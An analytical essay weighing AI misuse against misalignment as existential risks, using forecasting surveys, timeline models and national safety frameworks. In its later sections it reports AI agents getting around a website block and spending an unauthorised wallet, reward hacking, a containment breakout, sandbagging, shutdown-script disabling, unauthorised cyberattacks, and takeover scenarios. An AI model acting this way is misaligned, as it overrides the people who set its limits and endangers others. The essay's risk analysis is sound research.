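Many forecasters in the tournament doubted that attackers would find biological weapons very useful. Williams reports that they pointed out that an attacker cannot aim a pathogen at one enemy, and that other weapons are cheaper and easier to control. Most states and terrorists also want at least their own side to survive.

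However, a very few exceptions could be enough. If one person in 100 million wanted everyone dead, there would be about 80 such people in the world, and AI might give more of them the necessary skills. Someone could also cause extinction without wanting to. Some forecasters thought that a state without nuclear weapons might develop a pathogen as a deterrent. The pathogen could escape from a laboratory or, if used in a war, spread much further than planned.

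Reaching everyone is a more serious obstacle. A researcher at the think tank RAND calculates in Scientific American that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Forecasters in the tournament similarly noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes alone may have around ten thousand members, twice the number at which the tournament counted humanity as extinct.

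Engineered pandemics are the main objection to this premise. The RAND team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat because a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and AI could help spread the pathogens worldwide. Infecting everyone would still be difficult.

A misaligned system would face the same difficulty. Forecasters doubted that it would search every island and jungle village, since the people there would be no threat to it. But a system that had taken control could continue for decades, whereas a pathogen dies out when it runs out of people to infect. The system could also kill people as a side effect. For example, one team suggested that it might cool the planet because computers run better at low temperatures. The premise therefore favours misalignment only if the system stays in control, which makes the other two premises more important.

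*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats this threat as a form of loss of control, separate from misuse. It requires capable systems that develop the wrong goals, seek power to achieve them, and so leave humanity powerless. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance of a similar sequence by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

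- Powerful systems that plan and act become possible and affordable: 65%
- Developers have strong incentives to build them: 80%
- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use: 40%
- Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion: 65%

Multiplying these gives about 14%. Carlsmith's final estimate was about 5%, which implies a roughly 37% chance that damage on this scale would grow into a permanent loss of power for humanity. That is far higher than the superforecasters' numbers imply for engineered pathogens, where one in 80 catastrophes would end in extinction. But Carlsmith counts the loss of human control as an existential catastrophe even if people survive, so the two figures measure slightly different things.

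One objection is that such systems might never be built. Some tournament teams argued in 2022 that the methods of the time would not lead to AGI without another breakthrough. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Doubts about the technology therefore explain part of the superforecasters' low estimates, but the superforecasters considered extinction unlikely even with AGI.

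Those doubts deserve less weight now because both groups later underestimated AI progress. A more recent doubt concerns specific abilities. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, and that they would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have since acted autonomously and maliciously, much as the feared systems would, so the report's conclusion may not hold for long.

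*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI weaker than AGI, including systems already in use, belongs in discussions of existential risk. If so, someone who doubts that AGI will arrive can still worry about existential risk from AI. But this weakens the case for prioritizing misalignment, because weaker systems seem more likely to contribute by helping people fight or deceive one another than by taking control themselves.

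The reason to expect resistance is instrumental convergence, and one tournament team gave an example. An AI system finds that tampering with its reward is easier than earning it. People who notice will want to shut the system down or reprogram it. If the system can foresee this, it has a reason to stop them, even though it is not hostile to people in general. Other forecasters replied that the world's armed forces would fight back, and that people would not put AI in charge of critical systems. Others expected companies to give AI that control because it would be so much more efficient.

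Another objection is that people could also use AI to make a loss permanent. Past dictators all died eventually, and they depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. AI could replace many of those soldiers and officials and keep enforcing a regime's rules after its founder's death. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes two such cases under misuse: a dictatorship that uses AI to predict and crush dissent forever, and billionaires who become a permanent ruling class.

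AI-assisted seizures of power don't undermine the argument if only extinction counts, because a dictator needs people to rule over. They matter much more if any permanent loss counts. The argument seems fairly strong for extinction, provided that the systems it describes are possible, but considerably weaker for existential risk as a whole.

### Permanent losses without extinction

A broader standard also brings in more misalignment scenarios, as a follow-up to the tournament showed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it debated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Josh Rosenberg of the institute explained in a forum discussion that the main definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". In a collapse, the world economy would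 stay below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. The economy might do very well under AI control, and billions of people might survive with no say over their future.

Some permanent losses would be hard to blame on either misuse or misalignment. An essay published in January 2026 by Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* project describes two routes to human disempowerment and extinction: a sudden takeover by a rogue AI system and a gradual loss of influence. The gradual route need not involve an attacker or a rebellious system, and it would count as a structural risk in DeepMind's taxonomy.

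Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, compared misalignment with misuse under a broad standard of this kind. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied (56%). They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to give the probability that each of these scenarios was the cause:

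- One hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world (misalignment).
- Several AI systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically, and people die out or lose all control over the future (misalignment).
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some control over the future (misalignment).
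- People fight a war that AI has made worse.
- People intentionally misuse AI in some other way.
- Something else happens.

The named scenarios had similar median probabilities, all between 10% and 12.5%, while "something else" had the highest at 20%. The question assumed that a catastrophe had happened, so these numbers don't show how likely one is. They can still rank the scenarios, because dividing every scenario's chance by the same total doesn't change their order.

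Misalignment ranks first when the scenarios are grouped. The typical respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined probability of 50%. The mean for each named scenario was between 15% and 18%, so the three misalignment scenarios add up to 45% to 54%, compared with 30% to 36% for war and misuse together. Misalignment leads mainly because it has three entries, an advantage that misuse had in the Delphi study. Adding the probabilities also assumes that the scenarios exclude one another, which Clarke and colleagues admit was not entirely clear.

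The grouped order also depends on what respondents meant by "something else", which had a mean of 25%. If every such scenario were a form of misuse, human-caused catastrophes would rank first, with 55% to 61%. That seems unlikely, but most of these scenarios had no public description, so it is hard to say how to divide them.

Respondents disagreed strongly, even though the medians were similar across scenarios. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain). According to the Astral Codex Ten post, whose author had seen the unpublished full results, respondents tended to be more concerned about scenarios from their own field. People in policy were more concerned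 about war and misuse, and people in technical work about misalignment. The gap was hard to read from the graphs but looked like roughly 10% versus 15%.

Clarke and colleagues defined the catastrophe broadly, as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. Taken literally, this includes a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI system would have prevented if someone had built it in time. When commenters pointed this out, the researchers agreed that their instructions should have been clearer but doubted that the wording had distorted the results much.

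No clear majority of respondents considered misalignment the main route to permanent disaster, even though they had chosen to work on AI safety and governance. Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their probability for the best-known misalignment scenario, a single hostile superintelligence. No later survey appears to have asked safety researchers to choose between the same scenarios, so the most direct comparison of misuse and misalignment as existential risks is more than six years old.

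## How the ranking changes with the time horizon

An expert may rank misuse above misalignment for the next two years but below it for the next twenty. Criminals can already misuse today's AI systems, while the worst misalignment scenarios require systems that act more independently. This argument is plausible, but no published survey appears to have asked experts about both risks over two different periods. Forecasts of when these more independent systems will arrive differ by more than twenty years.

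### The period in the question and the date of the answer

Readers easily confuse the time horizon, which is the period a question covers, with the date when experts answered it. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel answered in late 2025 about harm between 2025 and 2030, and the study came out in June 2026. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported the results in July as the odds for "the next five years", although part of the 2025 to 2030 period was already over. The article also mentioned the previous week's news that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. The panel had answered months earlier, so its ratings could not take the breach into account.

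AI Impacts asked researchers in October 2023 how much concern various scenarios deserved over thirty years. The Delphi study, about two years later, asked about five years. Misuse ranked above misalignment in both surveys. If the order had differed, it would have been hard to tell whether the cause was the time horizon, two years of AI progress or the different respondents.

### An example with a crossing point

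Misuse needs only a capable system and a person willing to do harm with it, while a misaligned system has to carry out more of the steps on its own. Someone who thinks no system will be able to cause a disaster through misalignment for several years should rank misuse first in the short term, even if misalignment worries them more in the long term.

Suppose that misuse has a 1% chance of causing a disaster every year. Misalignment has no chance of doing so for five years, because the systems are too weak, and a 2% chance each year after that. The chance of at least one disaster is 100% minus the chance of getting through every year without one:

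- After 5 years, misuse: 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%
- After 5 years, misalignment: 0%
- After 20 years, misuse: 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%
- After 20 years, misalignment, with 15 dangerous years: 1 − 0.98¹⁵ = 26.1%

Misalignment overtakes misuse at the end of year ten. Misuse gains about one percentage point a year on misalignment during the five years before the dangerous systems arrive, and misalignment then closes the gap at about the same rate. Because the two rates are about equal, misalignment overtakes misuse after about twice the time the systems take to arrive. The table shows what happens if they arrive earlier or later.

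| First year of misalignment risk | Misalignment after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Overtakes misuse in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 5.9% | 14.9% | 30.5% | Year 4 |
| Year 6 | 0% | 9.6% | 26.1% | Year 10 |
| Year 11 | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | Year 20 |
| Misuse, for comparison | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | |

Two experts who agree on how dangerous each risk is per year could still rank the risks in opposite orders over a five-year horizon if one expects the relevant AI systems in year three and the other in year six.

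The date of a survey can also change how a single expert ranks the two risks. Someone who expects the danger from misalignment to begin in year six gives it no chance over the next five years. If they answer the same question three years later, the new five-year period includes three dangerous years. Even if their views haven't changed, they should then give misalignment 5.9% and misuse 4.9%.

These figures cover only how likely a disaster is. If a misalignment disaster would be larger or harder to undo than a misuse disaster, as in the extinction scenarios, misalignment could rank first by expected harm well before year ten.

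### Misuse by stronger systems

The example keeps the chance of misuse at 1% a year for two decades, which is hard to believe when AI systems are improving so quickly at tasks that attackers care about. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, in every completed run without human help. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It was only in April 2026 that the institute reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

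According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But the testers had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result does not mean that any subscriber could use the public version to break into a real company.

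These results are mainly relevant to misuse. The testers told the models to attack, and the models did, as they might for a criminal who got past the safeguards. Such a criminal would need far less skill than before. The results are less directly relevant to misalignment, because a model that attacks a network on request has not shown any sign that it would try to escape its developer's control.

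Safeguards help only while attackers have to use a company's own service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, can try to remove its safeguards. In its 2025 evaluations, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and in later tests it found smaller gaps. It cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the most recent jumps in ability.

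Those jumps have also become more frequent. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the institute's estimates of the longest cyber tasks that leading models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Tasks would become almost three times as long in a year at the earlier rate, and almost six times as long at the later one. The number of attacks may not grow as fast, since attackers also need a motive and a way to profit.

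Forecasters expect losses from cybercrime to grow. Victims reported almost $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts' median forecast of reported losses for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Both totals include crimes that involve no AI, so the $24 billion difference is a better guide to what faster progress would add. Experts who predicted high losses argued that AI favours attackers because defenders depend on old software and on people who make mistakes.

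More advanced AI could also make new kinds of misuse possible. A report from the Center on Long-Term Risk covers eight weapons technologies that transformative AI might improve. It classes bioweapons and cyberattacks as near-term risks, autonomous drones and automated military command as intermediate ones, and nanoweapons and orbital weapons as long-term ones. Better alignment would not be enough to prevent such misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that reducing the risk of catastrophic misuse of aligned AGI would require especially good governance, as well as more robust systems and technical controls.

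Defences may improve as well. After early evaluations of Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" cyber threshold, and it stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls. A model can reach this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. Defenders can use strong models to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them, though old equipment in hospitals and power stations may take years to replace.

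In the example, if the systems that make misalignment dangerous in year six also double the yearly chance of misuse to 2%, misalignment never catches up. After twenty years, the cumulative chance is 29.8% for misuse and 26.1% for misalignment. If better defences instead halve the yearly chance of misuse to 0.5% from year six, misalignment overtakes it in year nine. The case for ranking misalignment higher over long periods therefore depends on its risk growing faster than the risk of misuse, not just growing.

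### Misaligned behaviour already on record

The example's other assumption, that misalignment poses no risk for five years, also looks too simple. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set up a page to disclose misbehaviour by its AI agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 cases by mid-October, most from May or June, and describes them all as misalignment.

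In one case, a government website blocked an agent's request, and the agent got around the block to download 24 years of hospital bed data. In its written reasoning, the agent questioned several times whether this was ethical. In another case, a model came across a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the wallet to make a payment its task required. It first questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

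These cases are relevant to misalignment because nobody had asked for the harmful step. Forlini uses the term broadly, for any model that fails to follow instructions or acts in ways its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind might class some of these cases as mistakes, if the agent lacked important information. That explanation seems weak for these two examples, because in both the agent mentioned the problem in its reasoning.

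The harm in both cases was tiny compared with a million deaths, and neither involved a plan lasting months. They are still relevant to the longer term because the developer was slow to notice them, and a more capable system could do much more during a two-month delay. All four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October had happened in June, and the company did not know about three of them until August or September.

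The likely cause could also affect stronger systems. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, argued in September that OpenAI's automated graders had probably rewarded cheating they failed to detect, a form of reward hacking. In the hospital data case, the grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a grader itself misbehaved by trying to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

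OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. Precautions against misalignment can therefore improve over time, as defences against misuse can. But more advanced models do not always behave better. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or suppliers the target relies on.

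GPT-6 Astra is also one of the two models that broke into Zero Energy, so one system now combines strong hacking ability with a tendency to attack without permission, at least in simulations. This is a reason to think misalignment could cause serious harm over the next five years. It is weaker evidence for a permanent loss of control, which the International AI Safety Report still treated as hypothetical in 2026. According to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, the report found that experts disagree about whether such a loss is plausible.

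In the example, a small early risk changes the result less than you might expect. If misalignment has a 0.5% chance in each of the first five years, its five-year total rises to 2.5%, about half the figure for misuse, and it overtakes misuse in year eight instead of year ten.

### Surveys that cover more than one period

The World Economic Forum, the organisation behind the annual Davos meeting, asks directly about short and long periods. For *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), it asked more than 1,300 people, most of them not AI specialists, to judge 33 global risks, from armed conflict to pollution. The table shows where technological risks ranked over the periods to 2028 and to 2036.

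| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |
| Adverse outcomes of other frontier technologies | 33 | 25 |

AI rose by 25 places, more than any other risk. It overtook cyber insecurity and came within one place of misinformation. This may look like misalignment catching up with misuse, since people often commit cyberattacks and spread disinformation on purpose.

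The categories are too broad to support such a specific reading. "Adverse outcomes of AI" covers more than misalignment, and the report's chapter on AI discusses jobs, society and global security. A respondent who expected mass unemployment or autonomous weapons in the 2030s could have ranked AI high without thinking about misaligned goals. Cyber insecurity and misinformation also include plenty of harm that does not involve AI.

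Ranks also don't show how severe people think each risk is. Environmental risks dominate the ten-year list but not the two-year one, so misinformation and cyber insecurity could have fallen in the ranking even if respondents expected both to get worse. The survey does show that people from many fields expect most of the harm from AI to come later.

The rankings also depend on the year they were made. In 2022, the top risks included only one technological risk over the next two years (cyber insecurity, seventh) and one over the next ten (adverse technological advances, eighth), according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). By 2026, they included two over two years and three over ten.

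The Forecasting Research Institute has asked AI experts about several time periods. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, its panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

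| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 up to 2030 but only by 5 over the longer periods, because the yearly risk rises over time only in the slow scenario. Using rough yearly rates calculated from the totals, the risk in that scenario is about 0.02 percentage points a year until 2030 and more than double that until 2050. In the rapid scenario, it stays at about 0.2 points a year throughout. The experts therefore seem to expect a delay before the worst risks only if progress is slow, which fits the way the crossing point moves with the arrival date.

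The panel did not say how much of this risk comes from misuse and how much from misalignment, but forecasters did suggest likely causes of a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, a 50% chance of happening by 2035. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. They mentioned autonomous or AI-assisted military systems next most often, and deliberate weaponisation of AI less often.

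Cyberattacks and weaponisation are mostly misuse, while the infrastructure errors could be either misalignment or ordinary mistakes. Neither misuse nor misalignment clearly ranks higher. The institute's summary does not separate the causes of earlier events from those of later ones, so readers cannot tell from it whether the ranking changes with time.

Researchers answering the thirty-year question in the AI Impacts survey expressed more concern about misuse than misalignment, which is consistent with the idea that longer periods favour misalignment. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, only six years before the thirty-year period ended. With the rates in the example, a 24-year wait would put the crossing point after about 48 years, so even someone who fully accepted the argument should have ranked misuse first.

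### When more autonomous systems might arrive

Forecasts of AGI are the best available guide, though an imperfect one, to when severe misalignment might become possible. A system could do great damage without matching people at everything, and one that did match them would still need access to important equipment or institutions. Beliefs about AGI probably also affect how experts rank the two risks, as the University College London survey suggested.

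The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts about AGI that the same panel had made between 20 April and 11 May. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a very good professional, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039.

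The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance of AGI of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects events to move much faster. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that AI would probably be able to replace a leading company's human researchers sometime in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. The authors also think companies are not on track to align such a system, so for them misalignment is an urgent problem for the next two years.

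The biggest reason they changed their minds was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and a lower figure would weaken the case for 2027. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

The two sets of forecasts are about six months apart, and the panel could not have known about METR's estimate. Even within one group, forecasts can differ a lot depending on when people are asked. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In August, Kokotajlo still gave only even odds that AI would replace the researchers before 2029. Forecasts that move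 this quickly could move back if progress slows.

Recent forecasts, though, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The institute's panel shows the same tendency. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

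This record is a good reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel's median, but not necessarily as early as 2027. Software tasks are easy to check and train on, but progress could be slower on work whose results are less clear.

The forecasts differ enough to determine which risk ranks first in most surveys. If the danger in the example began when AGI arrived, the crossing point would be around the end of 2028 for an arrival at the end of 2027, and around 2074 for an arrival in 2050. An expert who expected AGI at the end of 2027 should rank misalignment first in a survey about the next five years, while one who expected it in 2050 should rank misuse first even in a survey about the next forty.

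## How the ranking differs between countries

Experts in different countries may rank misuse and misalignment differently, since they work under different governments and at different distances from the leading AI companies. No published survey appears to have measured this. The big international surveys either have too few people from most countries or have not reported answers by country, so most of the evidence comes from interviews and official documents that were not designed to rank the risks. This evidence weakly suggests that Chinese experts have put misuse first, but China's official guidance now covers misaligned behaviour in some detail.

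### Regions in the Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues' panel included people from 37 countries, but 167 of the 211 panellists who gave a region were in North America or Europe. The table shows how uncertain each region's result would be if 18% of its panellists chose a given risk as a top concern, which is roughly the share of the whole panel that chose misalignment.

| Region | Panellists | Rough 95% margin around 18% |
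|---|---|---|
| North America | 91 | 8 points either way |
| Europe | 76 | 9 points |
| Asia | 17 | 18 points |
| Oceania | 15 | 19 points |
| Middle East | 6 | 31 points |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | Too few to calculate |
| Africa | 2 | Too few to calculate |

The margin of error is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n), where p is the share and n is the number of people. For Asia this gives 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 17) = 0.18, so the true share could be from 0% to 36%. This formula is inaccurate for such small groups, and the Wilson interval, which is better, gives about 6% to 41%. Both assume a random sample, which this was not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

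Only 17 panellists were in Asia, so 18% of them is three people. At least seven would have to choose a risk for the difference from North America to look like more than chance. The severity ratings would be even less reliable, because panellists rated only the risks they knew about. If Asian panellists claimed expertise as often as other panellists, about eight of them rated misalignment and five rated weapons and cyberattacks.

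Readers can infer almost nothing about Asia from the overall result either. Suppose 18% of the panellists from other regions chose misalignment. The overall share would be 17% if none of the 17 panellists in Asia chose it and 25% if all of them did. An international panel can therefore produce much the same ranking whether or not panellists from its smaller regions agree with those from the larger ones.

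The results are also for regions rather than countries, and the few panellists from a country may not be typical of its experts. Many panellists became co-authors of the study, and its authors include three people from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and two from Tsinghua University. If all five took part and gave Asia as their region, they would be nearly a third of that region's panellists. People who work on AI safety full-time probably worry more about misalignment than the average Chinese AI researcher does.

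### Countries in the London survey

The University College London survey is much larger. Of the 3,765 respondents who named the country they worked in, about 940 (25%) were in the United States, 410 (11%) in the United Kingdom and 300 (8%) in China.

O'Donovan and colleagues report researchers' biggest worries by gender and type of employer, but not by country. Perhaps 260 of the researchers in China answered the open question about their biggest worry, which should be enough for a rough comparison. If 4% of them named alignment and control and 11% named malicious use, as in the whole sample, the margins of error would be about two and four percentage points.

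In the survey, researchers based in the UK did not differ substantially from the rest on any major issue. This was checked to see whether a worldwide sample of researchers could fairly be compared with surveys of the British public. The result is mild evidence against large national differences, but it mostly compares similar countries, since nearly two thirds of the respondents were in the US, the UK or the European Union.

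The comparison with the British public also suggests that concern about misuse is widespread. The three harms that researchers most often picked from a list were also the public's top three in a 2023 survey, and two of them, disinformation and cybercrime, are mostly misuse. However, the list may have given respondents little opportunity to choose misalignment, because it came from a survey of everyday effects on people's lives.

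Even this survey is too small to support findings about most poorer countries. It had 714 respondents in 47 low- and middle-income countries, but 60% of them worked in China or India, and the other 45 countries averaged about six respondents each. A finding about "African researchers" or "Latin American researchers" would in many cases rest on at most a few dozen people in very different countries.

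The questionnaire was also available only in English, and everyone invited had published in English. A researcher in Shanghai who posts papers on arXiv and answers an English survey from London probably follows many of the same debates as colleagues in California, which would make countries look more alike than they are.

### Evidence about Chinese experts

The closest thing to a Chinese ranking comes from a single major state-affiliated think tank. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the think tank published a report accepting that AGI could lead to a loss of control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought a loss of control was unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

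The think tank's reason is not specific to China, since an American who thought loss of control was unlikely in the near term could reach the same conclusion. A "governance priority" may also depend on what regulators can usefully do now, so a low ranking does not necessarily mean a low estimate of the danger.

Interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggest a similar pattern. Researchers discussed whether AI systems might improve themselves faster and faster, and participants who knew Chinese research communities described widespread scepticism there. One said that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Several European participants, particularly from Germany and the UK, also described scepticism, and one contrasted it with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset".

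If this is right, the main divide is between Silicon Valley and almost everyone else, not between the United States and China. Someone who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself has less reason to rank misalignment first. But the Chinese evidence is second-hand, the interviews were not about how misuse compares with misalignment, and the paper calls its international findings speculative.

Public statements show more concern. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found that Chinese scholars and policymakers clearly acknowledged long-term security risks from advanced AI, and that an influential minority of scholars had raised existential risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises the same comparison as finding that leaders in both countries were concerned about AGI, intelligence explosions and loss of control.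 Quotations can show that some experts in a country are concerned about a risk, but not how many are or which risks they would rank higher.

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) gives scores for China and Germany, although its participants were apparently not AI specialists. In the Chinese sample, misuse by criminals received the highest possible risk score, 100%, because everyone who rated it chose the top of the scale. AI surpassing human intelligence scored 40%. These two scores don't show how participants ranked misuse against misalignment, because surpassing human intelligence is not the same as pursuing the wrong goals. Many of the published scores are simple fractions, such as 40.0% and 72.7% (8/11), which suggests that only a handful of people rated each statement.

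### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

Official documents are more detailed than the surveys but harder to interpret. China's main example is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar, told China Central Television that the latest version is a benchmark that regulators may follow, according to excerpts in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

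Experts outside government contributed to the document. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the acknowledgements in version 2.0 include leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The document is therefore some evidence of what Chinese specialists think, but it includes only what a government committee was willing to publish.

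TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks by source and includes misalignment in all three of its categories. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, application risks from how people use it, and derivative risks from its wider effects on society.

| Category | Example of misuse or attack | Example of misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risks | Attackers insert instructions that get a model past its safeguards | A model takes permissions it was not given, deceives its testers or refuses instructions |
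| Application risks | People with little skill launch complex cyberattacks | An agent with a legitimate task attacks a computer system on its own initiative |
| Derivative risks | None in the category's definition | AI escapes human control |

The list begins with the technology and works outwards, so its order is not a ranking. The first inherent risk is "hallucination", in which a model makes things up, and the drafters surely do not consider that a greater danger than AI escaping human control. Attacks on models come one place before misaligned behaviour among the inherent risks, but that does not show that the drafters consider them more serious.

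The order also changes from one part of a document to another. Sheehan and Singer note that an appendix to version 2.0 put human control at the top of its principles for trustworthy AI. In version 3.0, "preventing loss of control" is in the last of the five governance principles. TC260 did not necessarily lose interest between the two versions, since that last principle describes runaway agents as a prominent risk and calls for legal, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. It mentions guarding against misuse in the same sentence.

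The amount of detail is a slightly better guide to priorities than the order. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the 2024 version treated loss of control as an extreme scenario in which AI develops self-awareness. By September 2026, TC260 was describing reported behaviour, with a text box on models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. Another box covers cyberattacks that AI systems carry out on their own.

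The preface goes further and warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, possibly beyond what people can foresee and control. This is hard to reconcile with the widespread scepticism the interviewees described, unless the committee and the researchers disagree or opinions have changed. Either way, the interviews are not a reliable guide to China's official view in late 2026.

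The coverage of misuse has also become more detailed. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Hong Yanqing, a Beijing law professor, considered the extreme risks one of the most important updates, and gave weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI as examples without ranking them.

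Binding rules might reveal priorities better than a voluntary list because they impose costs. According to Sheehan and Singer, China's rules have mainly aimed to control politically sensitive content, with less emphasis on data privacy, discrimination and jobs. Catastrophic misuse and loss of control would both rank low by that standard. But laws also lag behind events, and requiring a company to filter its chatbot's answers is easier than proving that a future system will stay under control.

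### Frameworks in other countries

The South Korean company NAVER puts loss of control first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the harms people worry about fall broadly into "loss of control" and "misuse". NAVER defines loss of control as AI severely disempowering the human species, and its examples of misuse include biochemical weapons.

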